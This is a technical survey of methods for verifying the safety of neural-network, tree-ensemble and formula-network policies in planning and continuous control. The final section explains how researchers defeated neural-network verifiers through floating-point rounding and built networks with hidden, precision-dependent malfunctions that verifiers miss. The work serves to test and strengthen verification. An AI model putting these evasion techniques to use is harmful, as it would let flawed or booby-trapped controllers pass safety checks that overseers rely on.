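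Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, introduced Veritas, a tool for several kinds of verification task on tree ensembles. For a transition test, Veritas searches for the required label's largest possible lead over its best rival. It starts with a box, which is a range for each variable, and narrows it until it overlaps only one leaf of each tree. All scores are constant inside such a box, so if the required label leads there, the policy picks it everywhere in the box. Veritas also gives upper and lower bounds on the largest lead, and an upper bound below 0 is enough to refute the query.

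Tree ensembles also create case splits, as networks do, with one case for each combination of leaves. Twenty trees with 16 leaves each have up to 16^20, or 2^80, combinations. Many of these are impossible because their conditions contradict each other, and the search is meant to avoid most of the rest.

### Turning constraints into trees

Veritas accepts only boxes as input constraints, but a transition test may contain a predicate such as x ≥ y or an update such as x′ = x + 1. The team therefore adds x′ as another input and converts each constraint into extra trees.

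For x′ = x + 1, with both variables between 0 and 5, 5 of the 36 pairs of values satisfy the constraint and 31 violate it. Each violating pair gets its own penalty tree, which adds a large negative score to the label being tested if x and x′ have those values, and 0 otherwise. The penalty is the lowest possible total minus the highest. If all totals lie between −2 and 0.25, the penalty is −2.25, which lowers any label's total to −2 or less, so that label can't beat any other. Veritas can then find a winning box only where the constraint holds.

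The number of penalty trees grows exponentially with the number of variables in a constraint. If each variable has ten values, a constraint on two variables needs at most 100 trees, and one on four needs up to 10,000. The team expects constraints in policy verification to involve few variables. Real-valued variables have too many values to list, so the team divides their range at the thresholds already in the ensemble. It then penalizes each combination of intervals in which the constraint cannot hold.

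Disjunctions could also cause an explosion in the number of queries. Six disjunctions of four parts each would require 4^6 = 4,096 queries, one for each way to choose a part from every disjunction. The team instead uses a single query with an added variable for each part that indicates whether the part is supposed to hold. Some of the extra trees penalize the label if a part is marked as true but is false, and one further tree per disjunction penalizes it if no part is marked as true.

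Applicability filtering similarly penalizes every label that is impossible in the current state. If every label were penalized, one would still have the highest total, so the team adds a do-nothing action that no penalized label can beat.

### Trees compared with networks

The tree policies were trained to imitate neural networks. For the problems with integer variables, the team recorded the networks' outputs on runs from 5,000 random start states and used them to train ensembles of 5 to 30 trees, with depths from 4 to 15. They simulated each ensemble from 10,000 start states and measured its average reward, how often it reached the goal, and its fidelity (the share of states in which it chose the same action as the network). Of the ensembles that were safe in simulation, they kept the one with the highest reward.

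In almost all cases, fidelity was close to 1.00, and the trees matched the network's reward and reached the goal as often as it did. The exception was Beluga, where good trees were sometimes hard to train. Beluga is a logistics problem from Airbus in which aircraft parts arrive in one order and the factory needs them in another. A state is unsafe if every storage rack is full.

The trees were faster to verify than their networks in every case but one, often by orders of magnitude. Schubert and Höller later reran the tree verifier and published the time for each policy in *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search*. The next table compares these times, in seconds, with Vinzent and Hoffmann's times for the networks. All runs used no filtering and the same time and memory limits, though the processors differed slightly.

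| Problem and network size | Network | Gradient-boosted trees | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Blocks, cost-aware, 32 | 311 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 Blocks, cost-ignoring, 64 | 613 | 58 | 19 |
| 6 Blocks, cost-aware, 64 | – | 3,153 | 2,118 |
| 8 Blocks, cost-ignoring, 64 | – | 12,140 | – |
| 8 Blocks, cost-aware, 64 | – | – | – |

(Gradient boosting trains each tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones, while a random forest trains its trees independently.)

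Some of the gain comes from the specialized solver, Veritas. Gurobi was competitive with it on the smallest Blocksworld policies, but Veritas was at least ten times as fast in all other comparisons with Gurobi and Z3. The team didn't publish the individual times for Z3 and Gurobi.

Trees also seem easier for tools without special support for them. nuXmv could only find unsafe runs in Transport on the networks. On the trees, it was about as fast as predicate abstraction for Beluga and for a version of Transport with an extra input, and some of its methods were faster there with filtering on. Predicate abstraction was better on Blocksworld and most of the original Transport problem. But nuXmv's own version of explicit predicate abstraction, the closest to the team's method, ran out of memory on every policy.

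### Verifying trees without predicates

Schubert and Höller verify the same tree policies without abstract states or transition tests. They represent sets of states as binary decision diagrams, graphs that can describe very large sets compactly by merging identical parts. Their verifier starts with the set of all start states and repeatedly computes all possible next states under the policy until it reaches an unsafe state or finds no new states. In the small system, it would start with {2, 3}, find that the policy stays in both states, and stop after one step.

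The verifier needs to know in which states the policy picks each label. It can work this out by going down all the trees together, often stopping before it reaches the leaves. Suppose one label leads another by 13 points and two trees are left. If the second label can gain at most 7 points on the first in one tree and 5 in the other, it can gain at most 12 in total, so the first label stays ahead. Using bounds on a network's outputs to avoid case splits is the same idea.

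The fastest version computes these regions only for the states it has just reached. It settled 27 of 30 policies, compared with 26 for predicate abstraction with Veritas. On the cost-aware policies for six blocks, the boosted trees took 138 seconds instead of 3,153, and the random forest took 12 instead of 2,118. Schubert and Höller's slower versions could settle two of the three policies on which the fastest version failed. A decision diagram can grow very large if the set of states has no compact description, so a user with enough hardware could reasonably run both methods.

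### Networks of logical formulas

Formula neural networks keep the layered structure of neural networks but replace the ReLUs with logical operations. The first layer turns the state into true-or-false features. Each hidden neuron combines some of these features with "and" or with "or", and the final layer computes a weighted sum of the results for each action. Training uses a smooth approximation of the logical operations to compute gradients.

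Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues tested such policies on 26 benchmarks in *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning* (2026). They trained the policies to imitate ordinary networks, either by classification, where the policy learns which action the network picks, or by regression, where it learns the network's score for every action. They also compared two sets of features. One has a feature for every possible value of every variable, such as "x = 3". The other uses the conditions that occur in the guards, the goal and the unsafety condition, such as "x ≥ 1".

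Putrich and colleagues verified the policies as well, using predicate abstraction with Z3 for the formula networks and Marabou for the ordinary ones. Each run had 24 hours and 16 GB. For each benchmark, the table uses the version with the best verification result:

| Policy | Proved safe | Proved unsafe | Not settled | Runs that reach the goal | Runs that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | 4 | 1 | 21 | 83% | 6% |
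| Classification, one feature per value | 0 | 7 | 19 | 81% | 6% |
| Classification, model conditions | 1 | 11 | 14 | 82% | 5% |
| Regression, one feature per value | 2 | 3 | 21 | 52% | 18% |
| Regression, model conditions | 4 | 12 | 10 | 57% | 12% |

The choice of features had a large effect. With the model's conditions as features, the average formula contained 6 to 8 conditions instead of 47 to 65, which shortens the queries. The verifier's use of many of the same conditions as predicates may also contribute, because a formula built only from those predicates has a fixed value throughout each group.

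The formula networks were often at least ten times as fast to verify. In the two most extreme cases, the time fell from 1,523 to 35 seconds and from 22,528 to 43 seconds, and both formula networks were proved safe. But most of the additional verdicts are "unsafe", and no version produced more safety proofs than the ordinary networks did. Classification preserved the quality of the policies but produced only one proof. Regression produced four, but its policies reached the goal much less often. At least 18 of the 21 unsettled ordinary networks could not have been proved safe anyway, because Putrich and colleagues found unsafe runs by simulating them.

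### What a proof about a replacement covers

A safety proof for a tree ensemble or a formula network does not by itself apply to the network it imitates, even when the two nearly always agree. If they chose the same action 99% of the time and their disagreements were independent, they would differ at least once in about 40% of 50-step runs. A single difference can determine whether a run is safe. In the small system, the two trees and the network agree in all six states, so a safety proof for the trees also applies to the network. Checking that agreement takes six evaluations, but for a system with millions of states it could be as hard as verifying the network directly.

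The tree-ensemble team checked whether Turtlebot, a small robot that steers by distance sensors, ever drives into a wall that is a given number of steps ahead. It does under one of the networks, but both tree ensembles trained to imitate that network are safe because they turn away at the last step. The team calls this a coincidence, since nothing in the training rewarded turning away. A formula network for Transport was also safe although the original network was not. Taking either proof as evidence that the original network was safe would have meant approving an unsafe policy.

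The proof is useful if the replacement is the policy that runs. The original network then only supplies training data, and the replacement must perform well enough itself. On the evidence so far, tree ensembles are the better choice, because they usually kept the network's quality and some could be proved safe when the network could not. This evidence comes from a few planning problems with few inputs, and it leaves out the 8-puzzle. Where only a network performs well enough, engineers can train it to keep its relaxed bounds tight, as some do for continuous control.

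Trees are also easier to repair than neural networks. Cascioli, Jain and colleagues, in *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, search for unsafe runs by simulation, identify the decisions that caused them, and change the leaf scores as little as possible so that the policy decides differently in those states. Each state uses only one leaf per tree, so few scores have to change, whereas any weight in a neural network might affect the decision. Changing a leaf's score also affects the other states that use that leaf. For example, if the first tree in the small ensemble gave reset a score of 1 for x < 4, lowering that score below 0.25 would correct the policy at both x = 2 and x = 3.

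Verifiers proved the repaired policy safe on six benchmarks but ran out of time or memory on most of the others. In the smallest Beluga problem, the original policy was unsafe from every start state. After the repair it was provably safe, and the share of runs that reached the goal rose from 85% to 100%. The cost-ignoring policy with eight blocks also became provably safe, but the share of its runs that reached the goal fell from 92% to 78%.

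A simpler policy makes each query easier but doesn't simplify the system it controls. In *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023) prove that safety is undecidable for decision-tree policies even in systems with the simplest dynamics, so no algorithm can settle every case. For runs of limited length, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which is believed to be harder than NP-complete. Safety is decidable for systems with finitely many states, but there can still be too many states for a verifier to finish, as the unsettled tree policies for eight blocks show.

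## How are expensive queries avoided for controllers of continuous systems?

A car's position or an aircraft's altitude can take any real value, so a system with such variables has infinitely many states. Its controller is often a network whose output is the control signal itself, such as an acceleration, rather than a score for each action. A common discrete-time model computes the next state as

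x′ = x + δ(F(x) + Bu),

where u is the network's output in state x, F describes how the system moves on its own, B describes how the signal affects each variable, and δ is the length of a time step.

In continuous systems, a fractional solution to a query is a valid state, so the verifier doesn't need the second search over whole numbers. However, the dynamics F often contain sines or products of variables, which a linear program cannot express. The verifier then has to over-approximate the dynamics as well as the network.

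In a continuous version of the small system, the state x can be any real number. The network output that used to be the score for reset is now u, which is added to x at each step, so x′ = x + u. The value of u is 0 up to x = 2, rises linearly to 0.5 at x = 2.5, and equals 3 − x from there on. States up to 2 therefore stay where they are, states between 2 and 2.5 move to 2x − 2, and states from 2.5 upwards move to 3. Runs start anywhere from 2 to 3, and every state with x ≤ 0 is unsafe. The controller is safe because these runs never leave the range from 2 to 3.

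### One query per cell and action

The method closest to predicate abstraction divides the state space into small boxes, called cells. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) applies it to networks that choose among a few actions. For each cell and action, a network verifier decides whether the network picks that action anywhere in the cell, which is the selection test from policy predicate abstraction. Without using the network again, the method then treats every action found in a cell as possible in all of the cell's states, bounds the states that can follow, and marks every cell that overlaps those bounds as reachable.

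Their first example was the mountain car, a standard control problem in which a weak car has to rock back and forth between two hills to get to the top of one. The network has five hidden layers of 30 neurons and chooses between pushing left, pushing right and not pushing. With 341,523 cells and three actions, the method needs about a million network queries. Julian and Kochenderfer compared three ways to answer them on a single processor:

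| Method | Cell-action pairs found | Seconds | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random states per cell | 344,126 | 173 | missed one action |
| ReluVal | 344,127 | 73 | none |
| Reluplex | 344,130 | 57,360 | three actions too many |

ReluVal propagates symbolic intervals and splits the input region when the resulting bounds are too loose. It was almost 800 times as fast as Reluplex, and even faster than sampling. The cells are small, so these bounds probably settled most queries with little or no splitting. Missing an action, as sampling did, is more dangerous than reporting an extra one, as Reluplex did, because it can hide a path to an unsafe state. Reluplex's three extra actions occurred just outside the cell boundaries, and a smaller numerical tolerance removed them.

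Once the actions were known, computing the reachable cells took only a few seconds. The network queries don't depend on the dynamics, so a verifier can reuse the answers under many assumptions about the environment. Julian and Kochenderfer proved that the car always reaches the goal if disturbances change the control signal by at most 0.25. In simulations with the worst disturbances, the car still reached the goal for any limit below 0.5. Over-approximation accounts for part of the gap between the two limits.

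Separating the network from the dynamics also reduces the number of network queries. Testing every pair of cells for a transition would take more than 100 billion tests per action. But the separation can add false transitions, such as the one from B to C in the earlier example with the operator "up".

The second example was an aircraft collision-avoidance system that chooses among nine instructions to the pilot. The analysis used 3.65 million cells and needed 32.8 million queries, which took Reluplex 175 CPU-hours. The method proved that no collision occurs if pilots accelerate within certain limits. The proof failed when pilots could delay by up to three seconds, but it succeeded again with a rule against reversing the instructions more than once.

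Most of these small cells are unnecessary. In the mountain-car problem, ReluVal found only 2,604 more cell-action pairs than there are cells, so at least 99% of the cells allow just one action. The verifier in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Sydney Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) therefore starts with one large cell and splits it only where the network picks more than one action. Before calling ReluVal on a cell, the verifier evaluates the network at the cell's corners. If two corners give different actions, the cell needs splitting anyway, so the verifier skips the call. It also uses the corners to determine which dimensions to split.

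On aircraft networks with four inputs, a uniform grid would have taken an estimated 16,000 seconds. Splitting cells only where necessary cut this to 2,500 seconds, and checking each cell's corners first cut it to 656 seconds. The corner check is another quick search for witnesses, but a cell with d inputs has 2^d corners, which is 16 for four inputs and more than a million for twenty. In the worst case, the number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

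*Formal Verification of Stochastic Systems with ReLU Neural Network Controllers* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) keeps the network and the dynamics in one query. The query contains a source cell, a target cell, linear dynamics and the two cases of every ReLU, so it is the continuous counterpart of the transition test. It checks whether the probability of a transition can be at least q. Checking only whether a transition is possible would rule out almost nothing, because the systems have normally distributed noise, under which almost any cell can follow any other with some tiny probability. A binary search finds the lowest q that the solver can refute. Finding it to within 0.01 takes seven network queries per pair of cells.

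### How errors grow from step to step

If the network outputs a continuous signal, a cell has no finite list of possible actions. A verifier can instead enclose all states reachable after one step in a simple shape, usually a box, and use that box as the starting set for the next step. Each calculation then contains one copy of the network, however long the run. However, any looseness in one box makes the next one larger.

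The small continuous system shows how quickly this can happen. The table gives the computed range of x after each step. The true range is always 2 to 3.

| Step | Intervals throughout | Exact range of u, added to the range of x | Linear bounds on x + u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 to 3 | 2 to 3 | 2 to 3 |
| 1 | 1 to 4 | 2 to 3.5 | 2 to 3 |
| 2 | −2 to 6 | 1.5 to 4 | 2 to 3 |
| 3 | −9 to 10 | 0.5 to 4.5 | 2 to 3 |
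| 4 | −24 to 18 | −1 to 5 | 2 to 3 |

With intervals, the computed range includes unsafe states after two steps. Using an exact solver for the network only delays this until step 4. In the first step, the state x can be 3 and the signal u can be 0.5, so their sum appears to reach 3.5, even though u is 0 when x is 3. The error comes from treating x and u as independent, so computing the network's output range more precisely cannot remove it.

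Bounding the sum directly preserves the dependence of h2 on x. When x is between 2 and 3, x′ equals 2x − 2 − h2. The lower line h2 ≥ 2x − 5 gives x′ ≤ 3, and the upper line h2 ≤ x − 2 gives x′ ≥ x, which is at least 2. The new range lies inside the old one, so x stays between 2 and 3 after every later step. This single calculation proves safety for runs of any length without any case splits.

Splitting also helps. If the verifier cuts the set into pieces half a unit long, the method in the middle column works too:

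- 2 to 2.5 leads to 2 to 3
- 2.5 to 3 leads to 2.5 to 3.5
- 3 to 3.5 leads to 2.5 to 3.5

Together the pieces stay between 2 and 3.5. The upper bound exceeds 3 by the length of one piece, so halving this error requires pieces half as long. This takes twice as many pieces for one variable and 64 times as many for six.

With several variables, boxes also lose the relations between the variables. For example, if each step rotates the state by 45 degrees around a fixed point, a square of states keeps its size, but the smallest upright box around the rotated square is about 1.41 times as wide. If the verifier draws a new box after every step, the width grows 32-fold in ten steps. Expressing the final state directly in terms of the starting state avoids this growth, because the box is then never more than 1.41 times as wide as the original square.

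A calculation over several time steps needs one copy of the network per step, which is why bounded model checking was so slow. Propagating linear bounds through all the copies avoids most of that computation because it doesn't require splitting any neurons. However, the bounds get looser with every undecided neuron they pass through. Marzari and colleagues note that the over-approximations in this kind of analysis become more conservative as the time horizon grows, and that splitting to compensate limits scalability.

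### Reachable sets in 2026

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) combines these ideas in an algorithm called CLIPPER. It represents a whole run as one graph with a copy of the network and the dynamics for each step. CLIPPER encloses the nonlinear dynamics from above and below with piecewise-linear functions on a grid, then relaxes these to one linear bound on each side. The dynamics then have the same form as the relaxed network, so the same GPU methods can bound both together.

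CLIPPER first computes a separate box for each step. If a box overlaps the unsafe states or misses the goal, CLIPPER tightens that box by computing bounds across several steps. If these bounds are also too loose, it can split a neuron, the starting region or the state at an intermediate step. Splitting an intermediate state has no counterpart in open-loop network verification. With 96 pieces in each case, splitting both the starting region and intermediate states made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting region, and took 15% to 25% longer.

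The next table covers the eight properties that hold among the twelve benchmarks of a 2025 competition for neural control systems. Times are in seconds, and a dash means the tool reached no conclusion.

| Benchmark | Variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA | OvertPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACC | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 60.4 | 12 |
| TORA 1 | 4 | 20 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 562 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 | 3,941 |
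| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | – | unsupported |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865.1 | 265.1 | unsupported |
| Navigation 2 | 4 | 30 | 105.5 | 7.4 | unsupported |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | – | – | unsupported |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | – | – | unsupported |

OvertPoly, an earlier tool from the same group, encodes the network and the dynamics as mixed-integer programs. CLIPPER replaces these programs with bounds and splits, which made verification 24 to 800 times as fast on the three benchmarks both tools solved. CORA, the strongest competitor, describes sets with shapes that can tilt. Akinwande and colleagues think this is why it beats CLIPPER on Unicycle and Navigation, where the set of states turns with the vehicle's heading, as in the example with the square.

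None of the six tools in the comparison solved the quadrotor or the docking problem. The docking problem has only four variables, so the number of variables alone doesn't explain the failure.

A more precise relaxation of the dynamics can also take longer to compute. For Unicycle, Akinwande and colleagues compared their relaxation with two alternatives that relax each cosine, sine and product separately. The alternatives gave a reachable set about 3.3 times smaller but took 88 seconds instead of 12. CLIPPER uses the faster relaxation and relies on splits where it is too loose.

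### Certificates

A certificate is a function of the state together with a condition on a single step. If the condition holds, the desired property holds for runs of any length, so the verifier does not need to follow runs.

A Lyapunov function V proves that a system settles at a rest point x\*. It is 0 at x\* and positive everywhere else, and it must satisfy

V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x)

for some fixed κ between 0 and 1 and every state x in a region that runs cannot leave. In the small system, V(x) = |x − 3| works for x between 2.25 and 3.75 with κ = ⅓. Each step reduces the distance to 3 by at least a third.

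A barrier function h proves safety. It is at least 0 in a region that contains all the starting states and none of the unsafe ones, and the condition ensures that it never becomes negative. If the system evolves in continuous time with velocity f(x), the condition is

∇h(x) · f(x) ≥ −αh(x) wherever h(x) ≥ 0,

for some α > 0. The function may decrease, but ever more slowly as it gets close to 0. With discrete steps, it is enough that h(x) ≥ 0 implies h(x′) ≥ 0. In the small system, h(x) = (x − 2)(3 − x) has this property. The earlier proof for the range from 2 to 3 already showed this, and it resembles the discrete proof, in which the only transition from B leads back to B.

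The query contains one copy of the controller whatever the horizon, but someone has to find the certificate first, often by training a second network. The Lyapunov condition then contains the controller once and the certificate network twice, for x and for x′, and it has to hold throughout a large region. Marzari and colleagues conclude that certificates move the difficulty of verification rather than remove it. Bounds without splits failed on the competition's certificate benchmark, which is consistent with this conclusion.

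### From dReal to bounds with splits

Much of the earlier work checked these conditions with dReal, an SMT solver for nonlinear formulas over real numbers. It narrows and splits boxes of states, and its "satisfiable" answers are correct only up to a small tolerance that the user chooses. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong et al., 2026) describes how to use α,β-CROWN for the same purpose. This verifier first tries a gradient search for a counterexample and one pass of linear bounds. It splits the region only if neither settles the question, and it can then bound tens of thousands of pieces at once.

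The condition needs some rewriting because α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes as input regions, while V has to decrease only in the region where V(x) < ρ. Requiring it to decrease throughout a surrounding box would often reject a valid certificate. Li and colleagues therefore let the verifier prove, for every x in the box, that

- V(x) ≥ ρ, or
- V decreases as required and x′ is still in the box.

A piece passes once the bounds prove that one of these alternatives holds throughout it. Pieces far from the rest point may pass through the first alternative without any analysis of the controller. Similarly, a guard that always fails made a disjunction easy in the discrete queries.

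Near the rest point, both sides of the Lyapunov condition go to 0, so even a slightly loose bound is too loose to prove the condition, and a verifier could keep splitting the states into smaller regions indefinitely. To avoid this, verifiers allow a small tolerance or leave out a tiny region around the rest point. If they leave out a region, they prove that every run enters it, but not that the run converges to the rest point.

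In continuous time, the condition also contains the gradient of V. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) extends α,β-CROWN to bound such gradients. It also adjusts the condition during verification, which avoids the repeated runs that earlier methods needed to find a provable region by bisection. On the systems it could formally verify, its method was 40 to 10,000 times as fast as dReal. This is the largest speedup over an SMT solver for these conditions among the published results here, although some of it presumably comes from the GPU.

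For smooth networks, *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) bounds the condition over each piece using the condition's slope at one point and a limit on its curvature. The error of this bound is proportional to w² for a piece of width w, while the error of a bound based only on a limit on the slope is proportional to w. If both constants of proportionality are 1, an error of 0.01 in six dimensions takes about a million pieces instead of a trillion. Each piece takes slightly more work, and the method doesn't apply to ReLU networks, whose slope changes abruptly.

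### Training a controller to pass the cheap test

The methods so far verify a controller that has already been trained. Engineers can also train the controller so that a single pass of linear bounds is enough to verify it.

In the small system, h2 can be active or inactive when x is between 2 and 3, so a bound that uses only h2 ≥ 0 gives x′ ≤ 2x − 2, which is at most 4. If we change the two neurons to ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(2x − 4), both are active throughout that range, u is exactly 3 − x, and every state in the range moves to 3 in one step. The simplest linear bounds prove this without optimizing a slope or splitting a neuron. However, the largest control signal doubles from 0.5 to 1, which is a real drawback if the signal stands for fuel or force.

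Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) automate such changes in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*. In each round of training, they use CROWN to compute a box that bounds the reachable states at each time step. The training penalty grows with the size of these boxes, their distance from the goal and their overlap with obstacles. CROWN's bounds are differentiable with respect to the controller's weights, so gradient descent can reduce the penalty.

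On a simple vehicle model, a linear controller reached the goal and avoided the obstacles in simulation, but its computed boxes overlapped an obstacle, so the quick test could not prove it safe. A network with hidden layers of 16, 32 and 16 neurons reached the goal in 24 steps, and all its boxes stayed clear of the obstacles. In another run, the box for step 23 lay inside the box for step 22, which proves, as in the small system, that the vehicle never leaves that box. The method also worked for a quadrotor model with six variables over 20 steps.

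To isolate the effect of the size penalty, Chaudhury and colleagues trained one controller with a weight of 4 on that term and another with a weight of 0.05. The vehicles behaved almost identically, but CROWN's boxes were much tighter for the controller with the larger weight. A good part of the looseness in the boxes therefore came from how the network computed its signal rather than from how the vehicle behaved. This agrees with the results on the ReluSplitter benchmark.

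The comparison doesn't show how much the method reduces performance, because both controllers had the size penalty to some degree and Chaudhury and colleagues did not measure the loss against a controller trained only for its task. Training also takes considerable computation, with 480,000 bound calculations over 20,000 rounds of 24 steps. That is worthwhile mainly if the verifier has to run often afterwards, for example while the vehicle is moving and its goals or obstacles change. The penalties don't guarantee a safe result, so the trained controller still has to pass the test.

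Certificates benefit from the same approach. Training on counterexamples improves a controller at individual points but may leave it hard to verify. Certified training instead divides the region into boxes, computes a lower bound on the condition in each, and adjusts the weights until all the bounds are positive, splitting boxes where this fails. For a two-dimensional quadrotor, Li and colleagues report that certified training produced a model five times as fast to verify as one trained on counterexamples.

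### Which savings depend on whole numbers or discrete actions?

The same order of tests can be used for continuous systems, and searching for counterexamples is easier because the results don't need rounding. Verifiers can also reuse earlier refutations. When Katz, Julian and colleagues split a cell, they recheck only the actions that were possible in the larger cell. The 2023 verifier for discrete policies similarly keeps refuted transitions when it splits a group.

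A verifier can check a label once and reuse the result for all its operators and targets only when actions are discrete. For a continuous signal, the range of u in a cell serves a similar purpose, but the small system shows how much precision a verifier loses when it uses that range and ignores how u depends on x.

Discrete actions make this connection harder to preserve. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* that controllers with an argmax tend to amplify the errors of reachability analysis. In the mountain-car problem, a cell on the border between pushing left and pushing right allows both actions, however small the cell is. The car's velocity can then differ by 0.003 after one step, and further steps can spread the states apart. If a controller's signal changes gradually, it varies little within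 a small cell, so smaller cells reduce this error.

Chang and colleagues convert such networks into decision trees before verifying them. Each node tests a linear combination of the inputs to determine either whether a neuron is active or which of two outputs is larger. The conversion leaves out branches that no input can reach. Verification was up to 21 times as fast for the mountain car and twice as fast for CartPole, which involves balancing a pole on a moving cart. Unlike the trees trained to imitate a network, these trees make exactly the same decisions as the original network, so a proof for the tree also applies to the network.

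Other ways of avoiding expensive queries do require whole numbers. Tightened predicates leave gaps between the groups of a discrete system, whereas neighbouring cells of a continuous system share a border. Refinement may also never end, because a verifier can always split a cell again. If a controller keeps some distance from the unsafe states, the bounds can be less exact, but if it only just meets its condition, the verifier may keep splitting cells until time runs out.

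## How far can the answers of relaxed tests and fast solvers be trusted?

A safety proof for a policy depends on many "no" answers, each of which rules out a transition between two groups of states. The faster methods weaken the queries, round numbers, or do both. Weakening a query can't invalidate a safety proof, but rounding or a small mistake in the formula can.

### False alarms and missed transitions

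A verifier that skips every exact test still produces valid safety proofs, but fewer of them. In the small system, for example, it reports an unsafe path from B to A because of the false witness x = 2.5.

The verifier therefore has to replay any unsafe path on the policy, as the 2023 verifier does. The replay should ideally use the program that will control the system rather than the verifier's copy of the network. An unsafe run found this way is real even if the solver or the network encoding contains a mistake, provided the operators describe the system correctly.

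A wrong "no" is harder to notice than a wrong "yes" because it leaves no run to replay. If the verifier wrongly rules out the only transition into a group, forward search never reaches that group. If the verifier later refines the abstraction and reuses old refutations, it also copies the wrong answer to every part of the two groups that the transition would connect. If each "no" independently had a 1 in 100,000 chance of being wrong, a proof with 10,000 of them would have about a 10% chance of containing an error. The error would matter only if the missing transition was part of an unsafe path.

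### When two outputs tie

The published transition test finds no action when two outputs tie, because its last inequality is strict. A running program often takes the first tied action in its list.

Suppose the stay output in the small network is 0 instead of 0.25. At x = 2 and x = 3, both outputs are then 0. If the program lists reset first, it resets from both starting states and reaches the unsafe state in one step. The verdict depends on how the formula treats ties:

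| Reset wins if | Stay wins if | Transitions from B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| r > t | t > r | none | safe |
| r ≥ t | t ≥ r | to A and to B | unsafe |
| r ≥ t | t > r | to A | unsafe |
| r > t | t ≥ r | to B | safe |

With strict inequalities throughout, the policy seems to pick no action in B, so the verifier wrongly reports that the policy is safe. Non-strict inequalities keep both transitions and are sound however the program breaks ties. They cause a false alarm if the program breaks ties in favor of stay, but a replay would expose it. The last two rows encode the program's tie-breaking rule, so the first is exact for programs that resolve ties to reset and the second for programs that resolve them to stay. Neither needs more constraints than the other versions.

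Solvers based on linear programming usually accept only non-strict bounds. A verifier that uses one must either weaken r > t to r ≥ t or strengthen it to r ≥ t + ε for some small ε. Strengthening could miss a real transition, so weakening is the safe choice, but it makes some refutations slightly harder. In the earlier example with stay at 0.75, interval bounds refuted one piece of B with a cap of exactly 0.75, but with r ≥ t that piece needs one more split.

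Tools for other verification tasks may not treat ties the way a policy verifier needs. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, assume that no two scores are equal. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, count a tie as a success for the correct class. Proving their property for the label "stay" would therefore not rule out a reset where the two outputs tie.

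Exact ties are probably rare in networks with ordinary trained weights. They are more likely in tree ensembles, which add up a small number of leaf scores. Rounding can also create ties. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, 0.25 minus a billionth rounds to 0.25.

### Verified networks that fail when they run

Networks usually run on 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have 24 significant binary digits. The number 2^24 + 1 needs 25, so the computer rounds it to 2^24. As a result, (2^24 + 1) − 2^24 gives 0, while (2^24 − 2^24) + 1 gives 1. With 64-bit numbers, both give 1. A network's output can therefore depend on the precision and on the order in which the program adds the terms of a weighted sum.

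Z3's exact arithmetic doesn't solve this problem, because its answer describes a network that computes exactly, whereas the deployed policy rounds.

Jia and Rinard exploited this difference to defeat MIPVerify, a verifier that is supposed to be exact. They trained image classifiers on handwritten digits and small photographs, and looked for images where MIPVerify wrongly claimed that no small change could alter the predicted class. Their attack had three steps:

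1. They darkened an image until MIPVerify could only just prove the claim.
2. They used MIPVerify to find the permitted change that brought the classifier closest to an error.
3. They added random changes of at most 0.0000002 per pixel until the running program misclassified the image.

In tests on 32 images from each dataset with five standard implementations of the same network, this worked in 82 of 320 cases. One implementation, which used a faster but less accurate algorithm, accounted for 32 of the 82.

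The looser verifier CROWN was less prone to false proofs. It proved the claim for 29 of the 32 original digit images but for none of the darkened ones. Loose bounds succeed only when the margin is fairly large, and a large margin also absorbs rounding errors. But this protection is accidental. By choosing the weights themselves, Jia and Rinard built a network for which CROWN's proof was wrong under all five implementations.

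Szász and colleagues built networks that behave differently on different computers. They gave a digit classifier an extra neuron that computes a sum such as 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, and used its output to trigger a malfunction. One of these networks classified 98.11% of digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another network's behavior depended on the order of addition. On the same GPU and with the same software, its accuracy was 0.11% when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten together.

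They ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on these networks, including β-CROWN but not Marabou. Every configuration missed the malfunction that depended on precision and the best hidden of the three malfunctions that depended on the order of addition, although the latter never occurred in the eight environments they tried. They prove that even interval arithmetic with careful rounding can miss a possible output if the program may add the numbers in a different order. If the program always uses the same order and precision, a verifier that follows both can compute valid bounds.

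### How much rounding matters for a policy

These failures were deliberate, and accidental ones are less likely when states are whole numbers. Jia and Rinard could shift each pixel by tiny amounts until an error appeared, but a state of x = 2 can't become 2.0000001. Rounding can change a policy's choice only if two outputs are nearly equal in an actual state of the system. In the small system, the outputs differ by at least 0.25 in every state and the computer represents all the numbers exactly, so rounding has no effect. But a group with millions of states may well contain near-ties. An engineer who gets a policy from an untrusted source also has to consider deliberate manipulation.

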